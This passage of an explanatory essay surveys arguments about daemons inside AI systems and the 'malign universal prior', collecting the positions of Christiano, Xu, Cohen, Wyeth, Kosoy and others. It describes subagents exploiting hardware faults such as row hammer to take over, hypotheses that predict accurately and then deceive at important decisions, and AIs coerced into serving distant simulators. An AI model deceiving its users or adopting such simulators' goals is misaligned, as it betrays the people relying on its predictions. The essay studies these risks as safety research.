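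But the AI still runs on a physical machine, and its immune system would cover only the attacks that are possible on the idealised one. It would guard against subagents corrupted by MCMC errors, because such subagents can also occur in the idealised computer. It would not account for those subagents using row hammer, an attack in which a program reads the same rows of memory so often that bits flip in neighbouring rows. A subagent could use this to change data that it could not change under the rules of the idealised computer.

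Taylor noted that agents with platonic goals have other problems too. Most efficient ways of reasoning about logic involve learning from experience, and the part that learns might discover hardware faults by itself. Daemons make it clearer that some hardware failures will be attacks rather than accidents. This matters because protection against random errors may fail against an opponent that chooses which bits to flip.

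She suggested that it might help to give the AI a general motive to have little impact on anything, which would cover the physical world even if its developers could not specify that world. The motive could restrain the AI as a whole, but a corrupted subagent might have lost it along with its original goal.

### Ten per cent at every level

Developers could accept a slower AI in return for stronger protection, but Taylor wanted some argument that this would not cripple it. She compared the problem to human society. In her example, the world spends 10 per cent more on security so that no nation can take it over, each nation spends 10 per cent more to guard against its cities, each city does the same against its inhabitants, and so on down to the organelles inside cells. Total spending would then rise by far more than 10 per cent.

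How much more depends on what each 10 per cent covers. If each level adds 10 per cent to the cost of everything inside it, including the security there, the increases multiply:

Total cost = original cost × 1.1^k, for k levels

If each level instead adds 10 per cent of the original cost, the increases only add up, to 1 + 0.1k times that cost.

| Levels | Cost if the increases multiply | Cost if the increases add up |
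|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.1 times | 1.1 times |
| 7 | 1.95 times | 1.7 times |
| 20 | 6.7 times | 3 times |
| 50 | 117 times | 6 times |

In both cases, the overhead grows without limit as levels are added. Taylor therefore expected that, if AI systems are nested in this way, better protection would eventually slow them by more than any fixed factor. She did not know how realistic this nesting was, but she thought its plausibility would hinder any formal analysis of alignment.

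At the scale of a real system, the figures are less alarming. Developers could make up for a factor of two by buying twice as many computers. A factor of 6.7 would be a serious handicap against a competitor without that overhead, though the competitor would be more likely to lose control of its system. And 50 levels is a lot, since the lowest level would contain 10^50 agents if each agent had ten subagents.

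### Daemons all the way down

Taylor assumed in the argument about whales that takeovers eventually stop. One commenter found it fairly plausible that they never do. In that case, an agent might accept that its daemons will sometimes take over from it, because it gains as much on average by taking over from others. It would mainly have to worry about cheats, which take over from their parents but put resources into defences so that nothing takes over from them. If competition inside the system were strong enough, diverting those resources would make the cheats lose.

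The commenter thought that, if defences also required more resources as systems became more complex, the orthogonality thesis would probably be false. The most efficient agents would pursue a "grand bargain" among whatever values efficient daemons tend to have, and human values would have little part in it. People might still get something by trading, if they refused to build an efficient but daemon-prone agent until they had confirmed it would give them enough in return. The commenter called this sort of arrangement radically confusing and doubted that humans would sort it out.

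Whether this would refute the thesis depends on how the thesis is stated. *Orthogonality Analysis and Metaethics 1* gives Bostrom's 2012 version, which claims only that intelligence and goals can in principle vary independently. An agent that pursues human values at a seventh of its rivals' speed would still be consistent with that claim. The slowdown from defending against daemons threatens a stronger claim, that an agent can pursue any goal as efficiently as any other. But the same paper suggests that "efficiency" would be a better word than "intelligence" for what the thesis is about, which brings the two claims closer together. If so, the highest levels of efficiency might be open only to agents with the daemons' values.

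The commenter thought that the loss of efficiency, even if it grew with complexity, was quite unlikely to be large enough to cause an unrecoverable problem for people today. But if it did grow, it would be impossible to prove that a safe AI can remain as efficient as an unsafe one no matter how large both become.

A later commenter, who already used the word "mesa-optimizer", doubted that a well-constructed mind would develop sophisticated daemons. The commenter's example was the human visual system, which does difficult work but never seems to try to take over the brain. The commenter thought it was speculative to blame daemons for some psychological disorders and silly to blame them for optical illusions.

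The visual system shows that a capable component need not become a rival to the whole. It is weaker evidence about an AI's components, because its job is narrow and gives it little use for long-term plans. Natural selection also had many generations to remove brains whose parts worked against one another, since animals with such brains would have left fewer descendants. An AI that has just trained a new component has no such history to rely on, and the component's job may be to make plans.

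## How could agents inside a hypothesis take over an ideal predictor?

Taylor's agent could decide whether to simulate aliens and ask them for a rocket, but Solomonoff induction has no such choice, because some short programs in the universal prior simulate universes where intelligent beings could evolve. In *What does the universal prior actually look like?* (November 2016), Christiano argued that such beings could work out that someone might be using their universe to make predictions, and could then choose those predictions to suit themselves. He believed they would probably supply the largest share of the weight behind any prediction that guided an important decision.

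In Christiano's example, people in the year 2020 build a camera for an AI, record its output as a string of bits, and use the universal prior to predict the next bits. They then base economically important decisions on the predictions. No computer can run Solomonoff induction, so he was asking what a perfect predictor would do if somebody had one.

### Two ways to describe a camera

One program that predicts the camera's data simulates our universe from the beginning and reports what the camera records. The universal prior penalises a program for its length but not its running time, so the computation needed to simulate a whole universe doesn't count against this program. Mark Xu, who restated the argument in *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign*, thought that a program simulating the whole universe would probably be shorter than one simulating Earth alone, because the universe began in a simpler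 state than Earth is in.

The honest program must also specify how the camera works, where it is and how it moves through space. Christiano noted that even picking out Earth from the other planets is fairly complicated. He concluded that the honest program would be long enough for a shorter one to compete with it.

The competitor he had in mind simulates a different universe, whose inhabitants simulate ours. Xu used an invented programming language to explain how this indirect approach could be shorter. In this language, programmers must type every letter ten times in a row unless it is inside quotation marks, so a program of 1,000 letters takes 10,000 characters. But the language also has a command, "exec", which runs ordinary code placed in quotation marks. With "exec", the same program takes only 1,044 characters. Nearly all the shortest programs in the invented language would use this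 command, and they would have any security flaws that the ordinary language has. Similarly, if another universe is simpler than ours, the shortest description of our camera may work by simulating that universe, and may therefore depend on what its inhabitants want.

### From a simple universe to a false prediction

Christiano thought a very short program could produce consequentialists, agents that choose actions for their outcomes. He guessed that a Turing machine, a simple idealised computer, might need only two to four internal states to run a rich universe. Given enough time, he thought, life would probably appear somewhere in that universe and spread until consequentialists controlled most of it.

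Xu tried to estimate how many bytes it takes to specify a universe with consequentialists, using Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off by fixed rules. He allowed about 4 bytes for the rules, 8 for a starting pattern and 2 for a way of reading the output. He rounded the total up to 16 bytes, or 128 bits, and suggested a range of 10 to 1,000 bytes for such universes in general. The 8 bytes for the starting pattern is the weakest figure, because Xu was guessing that intelligent life could grow from a pattern in a square of 8 by 8 cells, and he said he was no expert.

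A civilization in such a universe may eventually understand its physics completely. If the laws are simple, its members will realise that a short program simulates their universe, and that this program has a large weight in the universal prior. Because the program's output depends on what happens in their universe, they can influence the prior through their actions.

To control a program's predictions, the inhabitants of the universe it simulates have to guess how it turns events into output bits. They cannot see the rule it uses, but they can work out which rules would be shortest. If their universe began with a single live cell, for example, one short rule is to read that cell repeatedly. For our own universe, Xu imagined a rule that starts in the year 2100 and outputs 1 every hour if there is a cubic metre of iron on the Moon, and 0 if there isn't. Whoever controlled the iron would control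 that program's predictions, but the rule is too long to carry much weight.

The civilization can write its message in many places, guessing where a short rule might look, though most of these guesses will be wrong. Christiano answered in the comments on *Response to What does the universal prior actually look like*, a critical reply to his post, that very few reading rules pick out a particular camera on Earth either. The camera's builders weren't trying to make it easy for a program to find, whereas the civilization would design its signal for that purpose.

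To decide what to write, the civilization simulates other universes, looks for people who use the universal prior to make important decisions, and copies the data that their predictor has received. The copy must be perfect, because Solomonoff induction discards any program that gets a single bit wrong. When a decision comes that the civilization wants to influence, it writes a continuation that differs from the true one.

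Christiano expected some civilizations to "play it straight" and keep predicting accurately, but he thought most would have an agenda. In Xu's example, people use the prior to decide which program to write and run next. The civilization could make them write a program that served its values, or even one that brought its members into existence in our universe. If later observations contradict a false prediction, Solomonoff induction will discard the program that made it, so the civilization has to use its influence sparingly.

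Many civilizations might have no interest in taking over the predictor, but in the universal prior this makes less difference than one might expect. If only one in 1,000 of these universes contains a civilization that tries, their combined weight falls by a factor of 1,000, equivalent to making each program about 10 bits longer. Christiano later added that a civilization could use fewer resources on average by making the attempt with a probability of 1 per cent, which is equivalent to adding about 7 bits.

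### The anthropic update

The honest program must contain enough information to distinguish one camera from every other place where it could read data. The civilization can ignore nearly all of those places, because its message matters only where somebody is using the universal prior for an important decision. It therefore assumes it is dealing with such a case and chooses only among those, a step called the anthropic update.

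Suppose our universe contains 2^200 places from which a program could read a string of data, so specifying one takes 200 bits. Suppose also that all universes together contain only 2^100 predictions worth influencing. If civilizations choose among these at random, one in 2^100 will choose ours, which reduces their weight as much as 100 extra bits would. These 100 bits also cover the choice of our universe, whereas the honest program needs a separate description of our physics.

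An honest program could take the same shortcut if it contained an instruction to report whatever data are used to make an important prediction. But that instruction would need a definition of "important prediction" in code. The hostile program contains no such definition because the inhabitants of its universe work out which predictions are important, just as a program that can plan its way through a maze does not need to store the route.

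The civilization can also exploit the fact that a program's length depends on the language it is written in. Each user of the universal prior must choose a language, and a universe with a short description in one language may have a long one in another. A civilization can therefore concentrate on users whose language describes its universe briefly. Xu guessed that between one in a million and one in a billion universes would use such a language. By ignoring all the others, a civilization could multiply its weight where it mattered by a million to a billion, a gain of 20 to 30 bits. If only one decision in 1,000 is important, ignoring the rest gains another 10 bits. The civilization then predicts badly everywhere else, where it has nothing to gain.

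Christiano estimated that civilizations of this kind might have more than a millionth or a billionth of the prior's total weight, excluding programs that do nothing interesting. He called this "an absurdly high number", and it is high compared with the weight of a program that needs hundreds of bits to find a camera.

He also expected their share to grow as more data came in. Let q be the distribution of all the data that reach predictors used for important decisions. Averaged over those uses, no forecast can get a better logarithmic score than q itself. The civilizations choose their messages by sampling from an estimate of q, so until they start to distort the predictions, they should gain weight against any program that forecasts these data less well. This holds only on average, and only if they can estimate q accurately from inside their own universe.

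### A count in bits

The following figures are invented, but they show how the parts of the argument fit together:

| What the program must settle | Honest program | Hostile program |
|---|---|---|
| Physics of the simulated universe | 500 bits | 400 bits |
| Location of the camera | 200 bits | none |
| Output channel the civilization can control | none | 50 bits |
| Civilization's choice of target | none | 100 bits |
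| Total | 700 bits | 550 bits |

The choice of target reduces the program's weight as if it were written in the program, although it isn't. The hostile program has a 150-bit advantage, so it has 2^150 (about 10^45) times as much weight.

When the civilization finally writes a 1 where the camera will record a 0, Solomonoff induction gives the true answer a probability of about one in 10^45.

Now suppose that the output channel is harder to specify and everything else stays the same:

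| Output channel | Hostile total | Program with more weight | Probability of the honest answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 bits | 550 bits | Hostile, by 2^150 | About 1 in 10^45 |
| 190 bits | 690 bits | Hostile, by 1,024 | 0.1 per cent |
| 200 bits | 700 bits | Neither | 50 per cent |
| 210 bits | 710 bits | Honest, by 1,024 | 99.9 per cent |
| 250 bits | 750 bits | Honest, by 2^50 | All but about 1 in 10^15 |

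Between 190 and 210 bits, the hostile program grows by only 3 per cent, but the ideal predictor goes from almost certainly wrong to almost certainly right. Working out which program would win therefore requires estimating the difference between their lengths to within a few bits, and nobody has measured either length.

In the comments on *Response to What does the universal prior actually look like*, the critic who had replied to Christiano estimated that the hypothesis involving a civilization would take 96 bits: 18 for a universe in which consequentialists emerge, 18 for one whose output begins only after they can influence it, 40 for guessing correctly how to control that output, 15 for deciding to imitate important data and 5 for deciding to distort the predictions. He estimated that a program that searches directly for data behind important decisions and reports them, with no civilization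 involved, would take 30 bits. He left out the bits needed to select our camera from the important cases, since both hypotheses require them. By his estimates, the hypothesis with a civilization takes 66 more bits than the direct search.

Christiano replied that the last two items together implied that only about one civilization in a million would try, which he found surprisingly low but not indefensible. He also thought that a civilization could create a signal easier for a program to find than "an important prediction". The critic then lowered his figure for controlling the output from 40 bits to 25, which still left the civilization 51 bits behind. The two men used the same method of counting but disagreed over guesses that neither could check.

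### What the argument does not require

Christiano admitted in the same discussion that his original post had been unclear. Readers have found it difficult, and *Am I confused about the malign universal prior argument* begins by saying that the argument never made sense to its author, despite years of follow-up by others.

A 2018 clarification, which Xu found helpful, reduced the argument to one premise that does not mention aliens. The premise is that, for some strings, a program containing a reasoner who decides to output the string is shorter than the program people had in mind, such as one that simulates the camera. If so, the program containing the reasoner supplies most of that string's weight. Evolution in a simple universe is one way for a short program to produce a reasoner, but a program might also specify one directly.

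A hostile program need not be longer than an honest one. It contains the physics of another universe, a starting state and a rule for reading the output, with no added instruction to turn hostile. Xu explained that the inhabitants of that universe devise the plan to predict well and later deceive, so the plan adds nothing to the program's length. The program doesn't have to contain our physics either, because the inhabitants can discover our universe by searching through possible ones.

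The time this takes is no obstacle either. A civilization might need billions of years to evolve and longer to simulate its targets, so the reading rule must start very late. But a short program can specify an enormous number, such as 10 to the power of 10 billion. The rule could also start at some unusual pattern that the civilization would create when it was ready. The honest program has a similar problem, because it must start reading when the camera starts recording.

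Christiano's argument also does not imply that every prediction from the universal prior is corrupt. Civilizations have no reason to interfere with a string that nobody will use. Even for important strings, Xu thought the argument was closer to a claim that some civilizations would interfere than to a claim that all would. Most universes with consequentialists may be too complicated, or their inhabitants may have no interest in influencing us, but one simple enough universe whose inhabitants do would be enough.

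Some civilizations might want people to believe the truth, and would add weight to the correct continuation. The prediction would then be right, but its users could not treat its probability as a measure of the evidence about their camera, because most of the weight would reflect what the civilizations wanted them to believe. The civilizations affect our universe only through what people do after reading the predictions, so the argument does not require any simulated being to break out of a computer.

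### Influencing an AI through simulations

In 2007, Rolf Nelson had proposed on SL4 that people could protect themselves by changing what an AI does through making it doubt where it is. He imagined that in 2040 a rogue AI would be about to turn the whole Earth into computers to calculate some number to 400 decimal places. People would promise in advance what they would do if history went well instead. In 2050, they would ask a friendly AI to simulate the rogue AI that might have existed, with the same beliefs and observations. They would switch the simulated AI off before it finished its calculation if it tried to destroy humanity, and let it finish if it changed its mind.

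A real rogue AI that had read the promise could not be sure that it wasn't the simulated one. Suppose it thinks there is a 1 per cent chance that it is simulated. Destroying humanity would give it a 99.9 per cent chance of completing the calculation if it is real and no chance if it is simulated, or 98.9 per cent overall. If sparing humanity gives it a 99.5 per cent chance in both cases, it should spare humanity. Even a small doubt is enough, because sparing humanity barely lowers a real AI's chance of success. The plan also depends on the AI having a goal that it can achieve inside a simulation. A calculation can be completed there just as well, but an AI that wanted as many paperclips as possible might not count simulated ones.

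Nelson's blog page *Adam Elga on deterrence* (2007) lists six ways the plan could fail. For example, the AI might destroy the world before it considered that it could be in a simulation, or its programmers might be so sure that their own world was real that they built this belief into the AI. Nelson thought the plan was unlikely to succeed, but still likely enough to be worth trying given what was at stake. He also mentioned that the philosopher Adam Elga had described a similar case in 2004, with a villain called Dr. Evil instead of an AI. Elga had concluded, with some discomfort, that Dr. Evil should let himself be deterred.

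Bostrom discussed a related method, "anthropic capture", in *Superintelligence* (2014). The EA Forum's *Anthropic capture* defines it as a way of controlling an AI that thinks it might be in a simulation and therefore tries to behave as its simulators would want. Both Nelson and Bostrom thought this uncertainty might make a dangerous AI safer.

Arbital's *Distant superintelligences can coerce the most probable environment of your AI* describes how a distant superintelligence could use the idea against an AI that people are trying to keep safe. In its example, the AI tries to do what its programmers really want, and identifies them as whoever produces the keystrokes it receives. If the superintelligence simulates 999 copies of this AI, and the AI thinks it is equally likely to be any of them or the original, it will be 99.9 per cent sure that the superintelligence produces its keystrokes.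 It may then start to serve the superintelligence, even though nobody has changed its goals.

Arbital expected this attack to work by default under three conditions:

1. The AI reasons about what causes its observations, including the possibility that it is part of a simulation.
2. It expects distant superintelligences to care what happens in our part of the universe, and to use logical decision theories, under which an agent chooses as if it were also settling what accurate models of it will choose.
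3. Its goals refer to its environment in such a way that somebody who changes its beliefs about the environment can change what it tries to do.

Under the second condition, a superintelligence could affect an AI that it never contacts. The AI harms itself by modelling the superintelligence and concluding that the superintelligence probably runs the simulations. The superintelligence has a reason to make that conclusion true, because it can simulate an early AI with little computation and might gain everything that AI could ever control. It would be even better off if the AI believed in the simulations and it didn't have to run them.

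Arbital credited Christiano with noticing the security problem and Nelson with a less general version of it. A commenter, evidently Christiano, asked people not to call it "Christiano's hack" and said the problem had been clear to many people before he wrote about it, probably including Wei Dai.

The attack on the keystroke-reading AI works only if that AI thinks about distant superintelligences, and Arbital recommended that most AIs not do so. That restriction is impossible for Solomonoff induction, which has to weigh every program that fits the data, including programs that contain civilizations.

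## Does the malign-prior argument hold up?

Nobody has proved Christiano's argument, and no refutation has won general agreement. LessWrong's *Malign Prior Arguments*, an index page that Abram Demski last edited in February 2026, lists ten posts on the subject, published between June 2018 and April 2025. Some critics doubt that beings inside a program could carry out the plan Christiano described. Others accept that they might, but think a predictor would be right to take such beings into account, or that the problem would never affect an AI people can build.

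### Whether the beings could compute enough

In August 2024, the blogger nostalgebraist objected that a civilization inside a program can do only what a computer can do, and no computer can calculate the universal prior. The civilization therefore can't simulate a universe where someone uses the prior, because the simulation would have to produce that person's predictions. It could instead simulate people who use some computable approximation, but its behaviour, which affects the universal prior, may have no effect on the approximation.

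nostalgebraist expected it to have none. Anyone who designed a predictor for practical use would favour fast programs, and a program that simulates an entire universe, irrelevant galaxies included, is extremely slow. A predictor that did run such programs would create a different difficulty. One of them would be the program that contains the civilization, so the civilization's simulation of the predictor would include a slower copy of the civilization itself. If the copy ran at a thousandth of the original's speed, simulating its first million years would take a billion. By the time the simulation reached the moment when the predictor reads the message, that moment would lie in the civilization's own distant past.

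Defenders of the argument replied that a reasoner can often predict a process without running it. If a government asks ten experts for advice, one of them can guess which signals of competence it will trust, and where the other nine are weak, without building a copy of the government. Some chess programs judge positions quite well by playing them out with random moves, even though real opponents don't move at random.

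nostalgebraist doubted that such shortcuts would work here. Physicists can often ignore a small effect safely, but sometimes the small effect decides everything. The layer of air next to an aircraft wing is very thin, and a theory that leaves it out gets the forces on the wing badly wrong. The civilization's approximations would also be nested, because its simulated predictor would contain a civilization with a cruder simulation of a predictor, and so on. nostalgebraist admitted to having no idea where such a series would lead.

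Another commenter raised a version of the grandfather paradox, in which a civilization that could see a prediction of its own future could do the opposite. Making the prediction partly random avoids the contradiction, but the commenter suspected that any message would then be noise. A defender answered that the prediction would still convey 99 bits if only two of 2^100 possible actions were consistent with it. The commenter conceded that a prediction can be informative even when it and the action depend on each other, but thought that going further would take a proper mathematical model, which would be hard to build for such an unrealistic situation.

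The civilization does need an exact copy of the data the predictor has already received. But those data come from a camera, and what it records doesn't depend on the predictor's output until somebody acts on a prediction. If our universe is computable, a civilization could simulate the early data exactly and use approximate reasoning only to judge whether its message would influence the result. This weakens nostalgebraist's objection, though the civilization would still have to foresee what people do after reading the predictions.

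Christiano had said earlier that he never imagined anyone running all these programs. He was thinking of a system that reasons about the prior abstractly, much as a mathematician can prove facts about a number without writing out its digits. Such a system would reason about the civilization without simulating it, so the civilization would have a reason to send messages only if its choice was closely enough connected to the system's conclusions about it. Christiano expected many people to see this as the main disagreement, and he accepted that the argument fails if no civilization reasons this way.

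Late in the 2024 discussion, nostalgebraist suggested that civilizations might have a reason to leave the prior alone. If the deceivers and their victims are all beings inside programs, trying to work out which program they are in, a civilization that decides to deceive should expect similar civilizations to deceive it too. They would all be better off if none did. The commenter who had prompted this agreed that perhaps nobody tampers with the prior, but thought this would be because powerful agents would see the danger and stop trusting the prior, leaving few victims worth the effort.

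### Whether they could control the output

Michael Cohen, a critic of the argument, thought that the inhabitants of a program could not know how to influence its output. In his model, the program computes on some tapes and writes its output on another, which it never reads back. The inhabitants live on the working tapes, so they cannot learn what the program writes from anything they observe. If the program has 80 output instructions, each of which may write a 0, write a 1 or do nothing, there are 3^80, or about 10^38, possible output rules. However intelligent the inhabitants are, they have no reason to prefer one rule to another.

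Cohen also thought inhabitants who believed somebody was running their world for its predictions would want to keep those predictions accurate, because one wrong bit might end the simulation. He guessed that 31 out of 32 civilizations that tried to influence their output would be trying to survive.

Christiano agreed that the inhabitants could not know the output rule, but argued that this uncertainty lowers the honest program's weight just as much. Swapping 0 and 1, for example, halves the weight of both programs. To show how elaborate a rule for reading our camera must be, he supposed that our physics were Conway's Game of Life. The camera's data would then be recorded as the magnetization of part of a hard drive, spread over an arbitrary, moving arrangement of cells. A civilization could control things that are much easier to specify, such as a pattern of star-sized clumps of matter, a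 message in the highest-energy events in its universe, or a quadrillion cameras. He challenged Cohen to describe any rule for reading our camera for which Christiano could not find a simpler rule whose output a civilization could control.

Cohen answered with a different way of counting. A civilization's message matters to us only if it matches our camera, so the hostile hypothesis has to pay for choosing that camera as well. He compared it with a program that searches directly for data behind important decisions:

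Hostile hypothesis = C + E − A

Direct search = D + E − A

C is the number of bits needed to get a civilization that controls its output and chooses to imitate important data. D is the number needed to write the direct search, E is the number needed to specify a camera on Earth, and A is the number either program saves by considering only important predictions. E and A cancel, so only C and D need comparing. Christiano found it awkward to treat the number of bits needed to choose a target as the difference between two giant numbers, when it is the logarithm of the number of predictions the civilization wants to influence. But he accepted that the direct search was the main alternative. He still expected it to need more bits than a civilization whose message fitted a simpler description, such as whichever sequence appears most often.

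Cohen's estimates don't settle the matter, even on his own terms. He gave ranges as well as single figures. For the hostile hypothesis, the low ends add up to 47 bits and the high ends to 277. For the direct search, his range was 18 to 100 bits. He expected the figures to rise and fall together, so the extremes are unlikely to combine, but the ranges overlap.

Christiano and Cohen also disagreed about whether a civilization would bother to make the attempt. Christiano had suggested that it could save resources by trying only with some small probability. Cohen compared this to paying for a $100 pair of shoes with a probability of 1 per cent, which cuts the expected cost to $1 but also cuts the chance of getting the shoes. Christiano replied that influence isn't proportional to weight. If hostile programs have 1,000 times the honest program's weight, they control 99.9 per cent of the prediction,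 and with half that weight they still control 99.8 per cent. His reply is right when the lead is that large, but if the two sides had equal weight, halving the hostile weight would reduce its share from a half to a third.

### What accurate prediction guarantees

Solomonoff induction has a proven limit on its total error, and some readers think this makes it hard to exploit. One of them defended it in a comment on *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument*, which Cole Wyeth posted in April 2025. The limit follows from the definition of the prior. If an honest program of length L predicts every bit correctly, the true data have a weight of at least 2^−L. The probabilities that the predictor gave to the true bits, multiplied together, therefore satisfy:

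P(first bit) × P(second bit) × … ≥ 2^−L

With enough data, almost all of the probabilities the predictor gives to the truth must be close to 1, but the guarantee allows a few to be very small. In the earlier invented example, the honest program had 700 bits, and a hostile program that was 150 bits shorter made the predictor give the truth a probability of about 2^−150 at one critical moment. Four such errors multiply to about 2^−600, which is still above the limit of 2^−700, so the guarantee allows up to four.

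Another reader made the same point in words, arguing that an optimizer inside the prior can predict well on average while carefully timing its false predictions. This reader offered perhaps $400 for a post explaining why the error limits rule that out. The defender agreed that the limit he had in mind was on total expected error, and suggested looking at the proof.

A reviewer of Mark Xu's 2020 summary drew a more hopeful lesson from the same guarantee. The guarantee covers only computable worlds, which excludes any world that responds to the outputs of an uncomputable predictor. The reviewer concluded that hostile hypotheses do lasting harm only where the predictor's outputs affect the data or the world contains other such predictors. Solomonoff induction was already known to handle those cases badly, so the reviewer expected a good theory of agents that are part of their world to remove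 this problem too. A commenter objected that hostile agents could save their false predictions for important decisions on which nobody gets feedback, and did not see how such a theory would stop them.

### Whether it would be an attack at all

If simulations are common, a predictor that expects to be in one may be right. David Matolcsi's *"The Solomonoff Prior is Malign" is a special case of a simpler argument* (2024) describes how an honest predictor could still be manipulated. In its example, humanity has built a superintelligent Oracle and is in a territorial dispute with neighbouring aliens. Humanity asks the Oracle how likely the President is to approve of the decision ten years later if they go to war, and if they give in. By any normal calculation humanity would win, and the aliens' demands are unjust. But the Oracle has considered Bostrom's argument that we may be living in a simulation.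 If it concludes that it probably is in one, its answer depends on what it thinks the simulators want, because they can determine what the President says in ten years.

This story does not require the universal prior, which Matolcsi thought contributed little to Christiano's argument. It also shows why it is not very reassuring that the Oracles' conclusion is usually right. If 999 simulated Oracles and one real one all conclude that they are simulated, only the real one is wrong, but it is also the only one whose advice affects the real war.

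Wyeth used to think that the universal prior was a sound guide to belief, so if it gave simulators significant weight, people should too. He changed his mind at an agent foundations conference at Carnegie Mellon University, after talking to Demski, Vanessa Kosoy, Scott Garrabrant and especially Sam Eisenstat. He was persuaded by the argument that Solomonoff induction does not assume it is part of the universe it predicts. Its prior allows for data that come from inside a star or a cloud of dust. People know that anything reasoning about our universe must be a physical thing within it, such as a brain or a robot. Solomonoff induction needs extra bits to specify that fact, whereas a hypothesis about a universe whose inhabitants care only about influencing decision-makers already contains most of that information. Solomonoff induction therefore assigns simulators more probability than the evidence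 warrants, and Wyeth thought this mistake might leave it open to attack.

Wyeth compared the result to an argument for God. In that argument, it seems unlikely that you would be a thinking being rather than a rock, so perhaps a thinking being made you because it takes an interest in you, and you should try to do what it wants. Wyeth had expected Solomonoff induction to give this argument little weight because of Occam's razor. He now thinks it would give the argument more weight than people should, because it would assign a low probability to running inside a robot.

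Wei Dai had answered an earlier post of Wyeth's by comparing the weights of programs for a real and a simulated universe. Suppose the predictor's universe, Predictoria, and the hostile one, Adversaria, have the same laws of physics but different starting conditions. A program for the real Predictoria must specify the physics, Predictoria's starting conditions and the planet's location. A program for a simulated Predictoria must specify the same physics, Adversaria's starting conditions and the simulation's location. The two programs should be about equally long, and Adversaria may run a trillion simulations, so Dai concluded that the simulations would together far outweigh the original. After an intervention, the simulators could also restart from an untouched copy, which would keep their combined weight from falling over time.

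In the comments on his post, Wyeth denied that running a trillion simulations multiplies a civilization's weight by a trillion. If picking out one simulation among a trillion takes an extra 40 bits, each has about a trillionth of the weight that a single simulation would have, so the total hardly changes. Running more copies helps Adversaria only if a short program can find them without singling one out.

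Wyeth still doubts that the whole argument works, because Adversaria would have to meet so many conditions. It must be simple and evolve intelligent life, since a program that specified intelligence directly could point to Predictoria's predictor without going through Adversaria. The life must appear fairly early, because, as Demski had noticed, a pointer to a very late time may be too complicated. Its inhabitants must care a great deal about other universes, have enough computing power to spare, and perhaps coordinate with rivals in other universes. Predictoria should eventually learn that nobody intervenes, because few moments can be described briefly, but Wyeth admitted that this could take many years. He guesses that the universal prior probably isn't malign "in practice", and he isn't sure whether the question is purely academic.

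### False alarms and true ones

Christiano and Yudkowsky had argued about much the same point in comments, evidently theirs, under Arbital's article on distant superintelligences. Christiano distinguished two cases. In the weak case, the AI makes a few errors because it believes in simulators, and people correct each one, which limits the damage. He still called this a very hard constraint, because every prediction system might make the error at once and keep making it until a person stepped in. In the strong case, the AI is 99.999 per cent sure that it is in a simulation and could make tens of thousands of errors. He considered that a failure of learning, because a competent AI that had expected to be in a simulation a hundred times and been wrong each time should learn the general rule that it isn't in one.

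He added that an ideal predictor considers every way of reasoning, including simple ones that reject the simulation argument. People might debate whether it would give that argument a probability of 50 per cent or 99.999 per cent, but he did not think the probability could be so high that no amount of experience would lower it.

Yudkowsky asked whether these beliefs were errors. If distant superintelligences can influence the local AI only when it correctly predicts that they are running millions of copies of it, they have a strong reason to run those copies. A safeguard that removes only false beliefs would then fail, because the AI's belief about the copies would be true.

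Christiano's remedy works against simulators who keep interfering in small ways, or whom the AI keeps expecting to interfere. It does little against a belief that they will interfere at a single irreversible decision, because the AI gets no false alarms to learn from before then. Yudkowsky's reply is also incomplete, since a superintelligence must still think the gain is worthwhile and expect the local AI to reason about it accurately. But he was right that an AI could still be unsafe because of its true beliefs, even after its false ones are corrected.

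### Whether it matters for real AI

Charlie Steiner titled a 2022 post "The Solomonoff prior is malign. It's not a big deal." Xu had also suggested that the conclusion might not matter in practice, because the prior is so hard to compute. One of his readers estimated that if every atom tested one program in each Planck time, an interval far too short to measure, they could test about 10^250 programs before the heat death of the universe. That would cover only programs of up to about 800 bits.

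Such figures rule out a brute-force search through programs, but a forum reply, apparently by Kosoy, argued that real systems face the problem anyway. Any realistic AI must model a world far more complicated than itself. Because it can't fully simulate that world, it has to reason abstractly about which worlds are likely, as someone thinking about the universal prior would. If it finds a good reason to believe that an alien superintelligence would want to simulate it, it may rationally conclude that it is in such a simulation. An AI that learns its goals by watching people would be especially vulnerable. It might decide that the human it was watching was a "muman", a creature of the superintelligence Mu that only looked human, and adopt Mu's goals in the belief that these were the ones it was supposed to learn.

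Kosoy returned to the point in a review of Xu's summary, with a story about a being that wakes in a chalk circle surrounded by seven wizards. They have summoned it to save their world, and it wants to help whoever summoned it. But it wonders why it is the summoned being and not a milkmaid or a clump of water in the sea. It reasons that simulators would take a special interest in the one mind that could change this world, so the hypothesis that it is in a simulation explains its position very well. It concludes that the simulators are its true summoners and sets out to do what they want. Kosoy thinks the danger requires a preference for simple explanations, hypotheses stated in terms of the AI's own observations, and enough reasoning power to work out what simulators would do. Solomonoff induction has the first two, and many practical systems might too.

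One commenter found this weird from a human point of view. They said that people learn to care about concrete things, and they were confident that no argument about simulators would persuade them to stab their family. Kosoy asked them to suppose they were highly confident that simulators would send the whole family to heaven if they did it and to hell if they refused. The commenter couldn't imagine being more than 95 per cent sure of any such argument. Kosoy thought this only reflected how little anyone knows about other possible universes, and that a theory of simulators would be much more convincing if it explained the exact values of physical constants.

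In this exchange, the practical danger depends on how an AI forms its goals and how far it trusts abstract arguments. A commenter in the 2024 discussion thought that an AI developed from a language model would be unlikely to have a crude built-in module that works out where it is and acts on the result. That is reasonable, but it concerns only one design and doesn't show what a more capable system would conclude if it considered the question by itself. Another commenter on Xu's post argued that a predictor containing hypotheses much smarter than itself is already wasting computing power, so developers have an ordinary reason to avoid this. But real algorithms do waste computing power, as Taylor recognised when she gave up her hope that an efficient agent would have no daemons.

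People could in principle settle most of these disputes by a proof, a measurement or an experiment:

| Objection | Best reply | What would settle it |
|---|---|---|
| No simulated being can compute the prior or predict its user | It can reason approximately, and can copy the early data exactly | A mathematical model of a computable civilization that can, or provably cannot, sway an ideal predictor |
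| The beings don't know how a program reads their universe | Reading a camera on Earth also takes a complicated rule, and they can write in many places | The lengths of both programs on one chosen computer, to within a few bits |
| Solomonoff induction makes only a limited total error | A single error may be enough | A limit on errors at irreversible decisions, not just on their total |
| If simulations are common, the predictor is right | It overrates them because it doesn't expect to be part of the universe | The same comparison for a predictor that does expect this |
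| Real AI systems don't use the universal prior | Any AI that models a larger world has to reason about it abstractly | Tests of whether capable systems change their predictions or actions because of arguments about simulators |

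## Can prediction be redesigned so that hostile hypotheses do no harm?

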